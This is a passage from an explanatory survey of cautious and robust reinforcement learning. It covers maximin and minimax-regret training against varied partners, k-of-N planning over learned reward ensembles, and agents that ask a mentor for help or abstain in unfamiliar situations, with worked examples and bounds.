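Villin and colleagues first tested both objectives on a three-round prisoner's dilemma, which is small enough for exact calculation. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 4 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player can score between 0 and 15 in total.

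The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random, and several that react to the learner's moves by copying them, doing the opposite or holding a grudge. For the test, the team drew 512 new partners at random from those close to the original nine. The first three numeric columns are for the training scenarios.

| Policy | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret | Average score, new partners |
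|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 |
| Uniform training | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 |
| Random play | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 |

In training, each of the first three policies did best on the measure it was meant to optimise. The maximin policy mostly defects. Its hardest partner always defects, and the highest possible score against that partner is 3, which requires defecting every time. Nature therefore concentrated on this partner, and the learner had no practice with cooperative ones. Villin and colleagues found that the trained policy had no sensible reply when its partner cooperated.

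The maximin policy has a much higher worst regret than random play. Its worst regret, 9.00, comes from playing with a copy of itself. The two copies could score 12 each by cooperating, but they defect and score 3 each. Random play has its worst regret with partners who do the opposite of its last move. If such a partner starts by cooperating, constant defection would score 15, while random play averages 9.5.

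With these scenarios, no other policy can have the same worst score and a smaller worst regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. To score 3 against a partner who always defects, a policy has to defect in every round as long as its partner has only defected. Two copies of any such policy will defect in every round, which leaves them 9 points short of 12. Better training therefore can't remove the conflict between the two rules here.

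Training could still improve how the policy treats cooperative partners, since its worst score doesn't depend on them. The method mentioned earlier, which solves the regret problem again for levels the adversary has neglected, addresses a similar gap.

Minimax regret lowers the worst score from 3.00 to 2.26 but cuts the worst regret by more than half. Villin and colleagues prefer to target the worst score when a result below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery. For most other teamwork, a policy that can't cooperate even with itself seems a poor choice.

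The maximin policy scored highest on average with the new partners. Random changes to a partner's behaviour probably helped it, because a partner that always defected now sometimes cooperates, and a defector gains from that. The uniformly trained policy is close to one that cooperates until its partner defects, so a single random defection can end a profitable partnership.

### Results in the kitchen

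In the cooking game, two cooks fetch tomatoes, cook them, plate the soup and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each delivery. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and they can block each other. Villin and colleagues used two kitchens, Circuit and Cramped.

They made ten training partners and ten test partners by the same method, with different random seeds. Each partner differed in how much it valued the other player's reward and how averse it was to losses. The partners learned in separate small groups so that each group could develop its own habits. The team then trained three policies under each regime, each for up to 40 million steps. Nature sent the learner a random scenario with 5% probability, to keep its estimates of every score up to date.

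| Training regime | Training partners: average | Worst | New partners: average | Worst | Melting Pot: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Uniform | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Past versions of itself | 129.9 | 0.2 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
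| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

On Melting Pot's own scenarios, the maximin policy averaged about 14 soups per game and the uniformly trained policy about nine. With the least favourable partners, they delivered about 11 and five. The self-play policy averaged between 37% and 60% of the maximin policy's score, depending on the set of partners, and delivered fewer than two soups per game with the least favourable partners.

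Three baselines from Agapiou and colleagues averaged between 79 and 102 on the Melting Pot scenarios after training for 25 times as many steps. But they had no access to the ten training partners, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of varied partners than about the maximin objective.

### Why the cautious objective also won on average

The maximin policy's lead in average score is odd. The uniform regime trains directly for the plain average over the training partners, so no other regime should beat it on that measure. None did in the dilemma, where the calculations were exact, but in the kitchen the maximin policy beat it by 57 points. The uniformly trained policy was therefore at least 57 points, or nearly three soups, below the best average available, which means its training failed to find a good policy for its own objective.

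Villin and colleagues think that nature's shifting weights act as a curriculum. As the learner improves with one partner, nature shifts weight to those with whom the learner still fails, which leads it to try a wider range of behaviour. The learning curves fit this explanation. Under uniform training in the Circuit kitchen, the score in at least one scenario stayed near zero throughout.

If this is right, the result is about how to train and doesn't show that caution leaves average performance intact. A uniform regime with more training or a better learning algorithm might overtake the maximin policy on average, as it should in theory. Designers can use the same method without adopting the cautious objective by training more on the hard cases at first and returning to equal weights later. Villin and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

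The regret version came second, even though regret is the better target in principle. Its worst regret was lower than the maximin policy's with both the training partners and the new partners, but higher in the Melting Pot scenarios (187 compared with 118). Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best possible scores were too rough. Konti and colleagues found the same weakness with small hospitals.

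The evidence comes from three training runs in two kitchens. The difference of 102 points in average Melting Pot score is nearly five times its standard error, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain it. But the standard error covers only that variation. All the runs used the same ten training partners and the same ten test partners, and a different set might have changed the gap or the ranking. The worst scores in the table are averages over runs, so the worst single run scored lower.

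### Does the guarantee extend to new partners?

Villin and colleagues prove that a maximin policy's guarantee extends, in a weaker form, to new partners who behave like those in training. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities, in the situation where they differ most. If every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the policy's worst score falls by less than

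ε × T² × r / 2,

where T is the number of steps in a game and r is the largest reward in one step. A partner who acts a little differently changes the reward at that step, and also changes the situation in which all the later steps take place. The second effect builds up, so the allowed loss grows with the square of the game's length.

In the dilemma, the test partners were within 0.5 of the training partners, T was 3 and r was 5. The theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 0.5 × 3² × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points out of a possible 15. The maximin policy's worst training score was 3, so its guaranteed score is only above −8.25, which is uninformative because scores can't fall below 0. To guarantee a loss of less than 1 point, new partners would have to be within about 0.044 of the training partners, which allows their cooperation rate to shift by roughly two percentage points.

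The results were much better than the bound. The maximin policy's worst score stayed at 3.00, while the worst scores of the minimax-regret and uniformly trained policies rose. The first result follows without a theorem, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 point per round with any partner. The two increases are weak evidence of safety, because the team drew the new partners at random and didn't search for harmful ones.

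The bound becomes too loose to be useful in longer games. In a cooking game of only 100 steps, with 20 points per soup, the allowed loss would be 100,000ε. The theorem could rule out a loss of 100 points only if new partners matched the old ones to within 0.001, and two cooks who learned separately will hardly ever be that similar.

The maximin policy's worst score fell by 71%, from 225.3 with its training partners to 66.0 with the new ones, even though the same procedure had produced both sets. Its worst regret barely changed (266.0 and 266.4), so some of the new partners may have been ones with whom no policy could score highly. Even so, a designer who expected a score of at least 225 with new partners would have been badly wrong. The maximin policy's worst score with the new partners was still about twice that of the uniformly trained policy (66.0 compared with 33.6).

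The practical remedy is to train with a wider set of partners. *ROTATE* (2025) keeps generating new teammates during training and chooses them for the regret they cause the agent being trained. *PopGen* generates populations whose members behave differently, for example by taking on different kitchen jobs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) instead has models such as GPT-6 Astra write policies as computer programs for a newer version of Overcooked and for the card games Hanabi and Yokai. Some of these programs adapt to their partner during play.

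### Contests with held-out partners

Designers can still specialise their agents when the partners will be unfamiliar. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 held-out scenarios. All the teams knew the substrates in advance, and the contest's organisers reported that the winner had used hard-coded policies written for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating.

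A later contest tested language-model agents in written social situations, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike or agreeing on a pub. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted agents, which the organisers tested in 14 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar characters. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the public development scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. Every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

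The rankings also depended heavily on the partners. After the first round, five leading agents and the baseline played a final against one another. The agent that had led the first ranking came last, below the baseline, and the agent that had ranked fourth won.

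## Agents that learn caution from uncertainty about rewards

In most of the cases so far, the designers supplied the caution. Li and Huang set a loss limit, and GRAM's designers produced a robust gait by building an adversary to push the robot. Both approaches require the designers to have some idea of what could go wrong. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2021) describes an agent that has to work out for itself which actions are safe in an unfamiliar situation.

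In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of 11 actions. Ten are labels, which give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the eleventh always gives 0.25. After training, the agent sees a picture of clothing, such as a boot. None of the labels fits, so a person would probably take the 0.25. An ordinary agent predicts the reward for each action and picks the highest, so it chooses a label if it predicts more than 0.25 for at least one of them. A single neural network trained on the digits chose the eleventh action for fewer than 2% of clothing pictures.

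### Planning for the worst of several learned rewards

Mohammedalamen and colleagues train 2,000 networks to predict rewards from the same digits. Each network starts with different random settings and sees the examples in a different order. Their predictions agree for digits but vary for a boot, and GRAM uses the same sign to detect unfamiliar conditions. Together, the networks form an ensemble that represents the agent's beliefs. If 30% of them predict a high reward for an action, the agent treats a high reward as 30% likely.

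The agent plans with the k-of-N rule from Chen and Bowling's *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. The agent draws N reward functions from its beliefs, scores a policy under each, and averages the k lowest scores. The best policy is the one with the highest average.

As an invented example, suppose the networks' predictions for labelling the boot "8" are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The k lowest of N draws then have an expected average of (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)). The agent compares this with the 0.25 it can get from the eleventh action.

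| Rule | Value of the label "8" | CVaR over the worst k/N | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Label |
| 5-of-10 | 0.273 | 0.250 | Label |
| 1-of-10 | 0.091 | 0.050 | Eleventh action |
| 10-of-100 | 0.054 | 0.050 | Eleventh action |
| 1-of-20 | 0.048 | 0.025 | Eleventh action |

The agent plans for the average when k equals N, and for something closer to the worst case as k/N falls. If N grows while k/N stays the same, the rule approaches CVaR, taken over the agent's beliefs about the reward instead of over runs. The digit task involves no chance, so a method that guards only against unlucky runs would behave like an ordinary agent there.

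Two rules with the same ratio can produce different policies. Chen and Bowling tested this on simulated diabetes patients who choose an insulin dose at each of three daily meals and whose response to insulin is uncertain. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy for the least favourable 20% of patients, but did worse for the others. With more draws, the rule separates the worst fifth from the rest more sharply.

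### How the agent finds the policy

Chen and Bowling treat the problem as a game, much as the Alberta team did with restricted Nash response. Chance draws N reward functions, an opponent keeps the k that are worst for the agent's policy, and the agent acts without knowing which of them applies. The agent's equilibrium policy is the best k-of-N policy.

The agent searches for it with counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm developed for games such as poker. Here, an action's regret is the amount by which it would have beaten the current policy. In the digit task, the procedure is:

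1. The agent starts with a random policy.
2. It draws N networks, finds the k under which its current policy scores lowest, and averages their predictions.
3. It uses this average to calculate each action's regret, and adds that to a running total for the action.
4. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, and returns to step 2.

For example, suppose a new 1-of-10 agent labels the boot half the time and takes the eleventh action half the time. The worst network predicts a reward of 0.09 for the label, and the policy scores 0.17. Always taking the eleventh action would have scored 0.08 more, and always labelling would have scored 0.08 less, so the agent always takes the eleventh action in the next round.

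Mohammedalamen and colleagues run 100 rounds, so they need 2,000 networks when N is 20. They prove that the best policy found gets closer to the best possible k-of-N policy as the number of rounds grows, but the proof gives little assurance at 100 rounds. Their bound on the gap, which holds with 95% probability, is about 1.6 in the digit task, where rewards only range from 0 to 1. The better evidence that 100 rounds is enough is that the measured scores levelled off quickly and varied little between runs.

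### Asking for help with unfamiliar images

Mohammedalamen and colleagues call the eleventh action "ask for help", although to the agent it is only a number. They tested the agent on 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 handwritten letters, without further training on rewards.

When the agent planned for one image at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. The ordinary networks, each acting on its own predictions, asked for help with about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters. When the agent planned for all the images together, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters.

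The difference comes from how the rule picks the worst network. With all the images together, it picks a network whose predictions are low overall but may still be high for a particular boot. If the rule is applied to one image at a time, it picks the network with the lowest prediction for that boot. A designer who cares about each decision should therefore not apply the rule to an average over thousands of decisions.

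Caution lowered performance only slightly on familiar digits. Planning for one image at a time, the cautious 1-of-20 policy labelled 96.9% correctly and asked for help with 2.8%, while the 10-of-10 policy labelled 99.4% correctly. The paper defines no rewards for clothing. If labelling a clothing image as a digit earned zero reward, and clothing made up more than about 8% of the images, the cautious policy would earn a higher average reward than a policy that was 99.4% accurate on digits but asked for help with clothing as rarely as the ordinary networks did.

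The reward for asking for help also affects how cautious the agent is. With a reward of 0.5, the agent asked for help with nearly all the unfamiliar images, but the 1-of-20 policy also asked for help with 7.6% of the familiar digits. With a reward of 0.1, it asked less often about the unfamiliar images and almost never about the digits. Nobody answers these requests, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantees proved for agents that defer to a mentor.

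The agent also needs enough data to learn that asking is safe. The team added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1%, or 600 images, lowering k did not make the agent more cautious about unfamiliar images, because the networks had not yet learned that the reward for asking was constant. With 10%, lowering k increased caution more than it did with the full dataset. This may be because the networks then made similar predictions about the reward for asking, while their predictions about the labels still varied widely.

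### Caution without a fixed safe action

A designer could solve the first task by adding a detector for unfamiliar images and having the agent ask for help when one appears. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore designed a second task with no help action. Labelling an image as digit a gives a reward of a + 1 if correct and a penalty of (a + 2)/9 if wrong, so the reward and penalty are 1 and about 0.22 for a "0", and 10 and about 1.22 for a "9". If all ten digits are equally common, always choosing the same label averages −0.1 whichever label it is, but lower labels have smaller penalties. On images of clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose lower labels on average than the non-robust policies did. Detecting that the clothing was unfamiliar would not have been enough to make the agent choose a low label.

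A third task brings back the help action and adds a signal that shows whether help is available. The reward for asking is 0.05 when help is available and about −1.22 when it isn't, the same as for the worst wrong label. When help was available, the robust policies asked for it on unfamiliar images much more often than the other policies did. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low labels instead.

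Caution reduced performance more in this task. When the agent planned for one image at a time and help was available, the 1-of-20 policy labelled 84.1% of familiar digits correctly, compared with 99.3% for the 10-of-10 policy. It asked for help with another 10.4%, receiving a reward of 0.05 each time instead of the 1 to 10 it would have received for a correct label. The 5-of-10 policy still labelled 98.8% correctly, so most of the drop came from the most extreme settings.

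### Obstacles on the road

The last task requires planning over many steps. A car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. It can see two spaces ahead but can travel three spaces in a step. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space it crosses, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also appear on the road in the test.

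The non-robust policies almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The more robust policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, although no training example showed an obstacle on the road.

This happens because the training data doesn't determine the penalty for a collision on the road. The networks have learned that moving fast on the road earns reward and that hitting something in a ditch is penalised. Some of them apply the ditch penalty to collisions on the road, and others don't.

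A rough calculation shows how much the rule can affect a decision. Suppose a car travelling at speed 3 has an obstacle ahead and the other lane is clear. Changing lanes loses one space of progress, so it earns 2. Driving on earns 3, minus 6 if collisions on the road are penalised. If 10% of the networks carry the penalty over, driving on has an average value of 2.4, so an agent that plans for the average hits the obstacle. But among 20 randomly drawn networks, there is an 88% chance that at least one carries the penalty over. This lowers the value of driving on to about −2.3 for a 1-of-20 agent, so it changes lanes. The share of networks that must carry the penalty over before the agent changes lanes is about 17% for the average-case agent and just under 1% for the 1-of-20 agent.

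The agent's caution comes only from uncertainty about rewards. When it replans for the new road, it knows exactly how the car moves and how obstacles appear. Yet Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce their problem with a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time, and snow also changes how a car moves. Chen and Bowling explain why uncertainty about movement is harder to plan for. Each movement gives the agent information about how the car will respond next, so the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

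The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Training the 2,000 networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each image experiment and 833 processor hours for the driving task, even though the driving world is tiny. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that epistemic neural networks, the idea behind GRAM's epinet, could replace the ensemble.

### When the networks agree on a wrong reward

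If none of the networks extends the collision penalty to the road, driving on will look safe in every draw, and no choice of k and N will slow the car down. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 version of the paper that robust planning produces caution only if the agent is uncertain about the right things.

When the 1-of-20 policy didn't ask for help with a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as "o", "s" or "z". The networks had learned from similar shapes, so they agreed that an "o" was a 0. The same kind of agreement could have worse results if a sign closely resembled a familiar one but meant something else.

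Adding more networks to the ensemble doesn't necessarily help. The networks share the same architecture and training data, so they can all generalise wrongly in the same way. Their disagreement reflects how much their predictions depend on the random initialisation and the order of the training examples, so it may be much smaller than the agent's real uncertainty.

### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

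*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies this kind of mistake in an agent that keeps acting where it receives no feedback. In a monitored Markov decision process, every action has a reward, but the agent sees it only some of the time. The paper's example is a robot that waters house plants. The owner may praise or correct the robot when they are home, but the plants still need water when they are away.

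The simulated robot moves around a 100-square room with eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. A network learns to predict these rewards using the cases where the robot sees them, and the robot uses the predictions to learn what to do everywhere.

This works well when the unobserved part of the room resembles the observed part. In one version, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room but learned to water plants properly in both halves. In principle, the problem is unsolvable, since nothing the robot observes rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. The robot succeeded because the network treated plants the same way everywhere, and the plants in this room were the same in both halves.

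In the next version, the observed half had four ordinary plants, and the other half had four ordinary plants and four cacti. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed that penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though its input represented the two differently.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this over-generalisation by dividing the average squared prediction error where rewards are hidden by the error where they are visible. A ratio near 1 means the network predicts about as accurately in both cases. The ratio was 1.004 in the first room and about 2 billion in the room with cacti. The second figure exaggerates the difference between the rooms because the error in the observed half was almost zero, and dividing by it inflates any mistake. The figure's reported margin of error is more than 30,000 times the estimate. The clearer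 evidence is that the prediction error for cacti stayed high throughout training while the error for observed plants fell almost to zero, so measuring accuracy only where the robot received feedback would not have revealed the failure elsewhere.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the cautious method in a third room, the "botanical garden". The observed half contained plants and cacti, so the robot could learn that watering some things is harmful. The other half also contained new kinds of plant. The team trained 500 reward networks, repeatedly drew ten, and averaged the k lowest of their predictions. The robot then learned its policy from these averages.

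The table gives the average number of waterings per run. Each kind of plant is represented by three numbers, with 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus.

| Kind of plant | Single network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, observed half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unobserved half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
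| New (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The single-network robot watered the 1, 0, 0 plant about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this plant looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The 1-of-10 robot watered it less than a fifth as often, but watered ordinary plants more often than the single-network robot did.

About 85% of the fall from 4.01 to 0.75 came from moving from a single network to the 10-of-10 average, which didn't require pessimism. The single-network figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02, so the robot's behaviour seems to have depended heavily on which network it had. Compared with 10-of-10, the 1-of-10 rule reduced watering of the 1, 0, 0 plant by another 39% and watering of ordinary plants by about 12%.

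Watering the new plants less is cautious only if too much water is the main danger. None of the robots watered two other kinds of new plant, which would have died if they had needed water. The garden also doesn't show whether an ensemble would have spared the cacti in the earlier room, where the robot had never seen a plant it should leave dry.

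## Handing over control or abstaining in unfamiliar situations

In the digit task, asking for help was an action with a fixed reward, and nobody had to provide the help. In other settings, an agent that stops acting on its own needs either someone who can take over or a safe way of doing nothing. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, ran an early test of when such an agent should stop. They asked whether agents could avoid a familiar danger in new environments.

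### A known danger in new places

Kenton and colleagues' simpler test used 5 × 5 grids, each with one goal square and one lava square. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping on the lava. If it did neither within 50 steps, the run ended with no reward. They counted lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still walked into lava on new ones, and a standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 grids.

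Averaging the action values of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced catastrophes. In one new grid, one of the nine networks would have stepped into the lava, but the average avoided it. Adding a blocker, a classifier that had learned from the agent's training runs which steps end in lava, also reduced catastrophes significantly. If the blocker rejected the agent's preferred step as too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and the run ended if the blocker rejected every step. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe steps.

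Neither averaging nor voting helped much in a simplified version of CoinRun where lava was the only hazard. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents led to about as many catastrophes on new levels as using a single agent, with a slight improvement only for the 10-level set. The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid, where lava comes one step after the bad decision. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later, and it can do nothing in between to avoid it.

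They then tested whether the agents could at least predict a catastrophe and call a human. Their warning score combined the average of the five agents' estimates of future reward with the standard deviation, which measures disagreement. For agents trained on 10 levels and tested on 1,000 new ones, adding the disagreement improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less when the warning had to cover the next ten steps, and less after training on more levels. Such short notice limits the score's practical value, because an agent one step from the lava is usually already in the air, and a human could only help before the jump.

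### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make deferring to a mentor part of how the agent plans. Their agent is an idealised design with unlimited computing power. It has a set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after any action. The agent gives each model a probability and updates these as it learns. At every step, it does the following:

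1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share, β.
2. It scores each policy by its lowest expected future reward under any of those models, and picks the policy with the highest score. This score is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
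4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's score beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

Suppose there are four world-models and two plans, with these invented values:

| World-model | Probability | Usual plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 12% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 3% | 0.3 | 0 |

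An agent that maximised expected value would choose the new plan, which averages 0.73 against 0.48. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β. The last column below assumes that the mentor would follow the new plan and that the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| β | Models kept | Worst case, usual plan | Worst case, new plan | Agent's choice | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
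| 0.50 | A | 0.5 | 0.9 | New | 0% |
| 0.80 | A, B | 0.5 | 0.7 | New | 6% |
| 0.95 | A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.1 | Usual | 19% |
| 0.98 | All four | 0.3 | 0 | Usual | 23% |

At 0.95, the agent won't try the new plan itself but will sometimes let the mentor try it.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. Imagine a world-model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then pays no reward ever again. If the agent initially gives this model probability w, the chance that the agent's own action is ever the first to cause E is at most

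(1 − β)/w.

In the proof, the imagined model and the true one make identical predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can change their relative probabilities. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far below its starting value. With β close enough to 1, the agent therefore always keeps the imagined model, under which any plan that causes E immediately is worth zero. The agent picks another plan, or defers if every plan is worth zero.

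The theorem requires the agent's set of models to contain both the true world, which is assumed, and the imagined model. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it contains the imagined model by including every model up to some level of computational complexity and requiring that a program can check for E within a related limit. Nobody has to define E or even recognise it when it happens. But the required β can be very close to 1. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β above 0.99999999.

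The protection also covers harmless and useful novelties, so the agent avoids those too. The protection against E ends once the mentor has caused E, because E then has a precedent.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring tends to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

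Cohen discussed the design's weaknesses on the AI Alignment Forum, posting as michaelcohen (2020). The agent is impossible to compute in practice, and it is unclear how useful it would be at a β high enough to be safe. In a comment, Rohin Shah suggested that such an agent might always defer. The theorem rules that out for any fixed β below 1, but it doesn't limit how long the agent may keep deferring.

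### Guarantees with a mentor

We need stronger assumptions to say how quickly an agent improves. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a problem it calls "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it can learn only by trying them, it has to guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess.

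When an agent faces an unfamiliar situation, a mentor can show it what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that makes T decisions, each with some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T decisions without catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers. It can reuse an answer in a similar situation because of an assumption they call local generalisation, under which copying the mentor's earlier action adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

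They prove that even with a perfect mentor, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose L is 1 and a million situations fall at random along a line of length 1. The line has 10,000 sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them leave the agent about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

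The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then mostly follows a standard learning method. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one where it asked and the mentor chose that action. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help limits the harm from each.

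The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions affect what happens later and who must also earn reward. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting point, minus what the agent earns. Reward is at most 1 per step, so over T steps, straying from the mentor's path can reduce the agent's total reward by no more than about T. If the risk of straying shrinks as T grows, the regret per step shrinks too.

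The table compares these guarantees with those of Cohen and Hutter and with a method that uses no mentor. It shows only how the bounds grow with T, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here, n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Work | Regret measured against | Bound on regret | Bound on asking or abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor's expected future reward | Shortfall vanishes eventually, at no stated rate | Chance of asking tends to 0, at no stated rate |
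| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) requests |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Mentor's total reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) requests |
| Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn* | Better of acting and abstaining, for each input | T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus T times the share of very unfamiliar inputs | No separate bound on abstentions |

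In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the agent asks for help with a shrinking share of them. But the reduction is small when situations are complicated. Taken at face value, the 2025 formula implies that an agent making a million decisions asks about 32,000 times if situations have one dimension and about 530,000 times if they have ten.

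### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut's agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. For each new input, it can commit, which means following that policy, or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what reward it would have received by committing. Liaw and Plaut measure unfamiliarity as distance from a point where the policy gets a positive reward, and assume that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

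They prove that an agent that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret when extreme inputs are common enough. But caution doesn't always help either. Suppose every input is at distance T, and the policy either earns 1 every time or loses LT − 1 every time. The agent can only find out which by trying, and in the bad case one try loses LT − 1. In the good case, never trying forgoes a reward of 1 on each of the T inputs. Either way the regret can grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret per input goes to zero.

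Their algorithm works between these extremes. It defines a trusted region with a radius of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of inputs, and divides it into small boxes. Inside the region, it commits in each box until it has enough evidence that the average reward there is negative, and abstains in that box from then on. Outside the region, it always abstains, so if most inputs are very unfamiliar, the agent will abstain on most of them, even if its policy would have worked.

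Because of its logarithmic factors, the first part of the bound is about 1.9 million before constants for a million inputs in one dimension, while never acting would give a regret of at most a million. This part is smaller than the number of inputs only beyond roughly 25 million inputs. The algorithm may do better in practice. On a conference poster, Liaw and Plaut show simulations with up to 500,000 inputs in which a standard exploring algorithm did badly when extreme inputs were common, while theirs had much lower regret.

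The trusted region's radius is about 14 for a million inputs, so one exploratory commitment can lose up to about 14L. The radius grows with T, so an agent with a longer job takes larger risks. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, because enough later rewards can always make up for it. That may suit a trading program, whose losses are financial, but a medical robot can't compensate for a death by treating more patients.

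### Who answers, and what happens in the meantime

Guarantees relative to a mentor are of little use if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if that person would never accidentally take those actions alone. Their agent's safety therefore doesn't depend on the mentor stepping in.

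Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, even though supervisors are scarce. Commercial pressure may push companies to deploy them unsupervised anyway, which is one reason to study agents that abstain without help.

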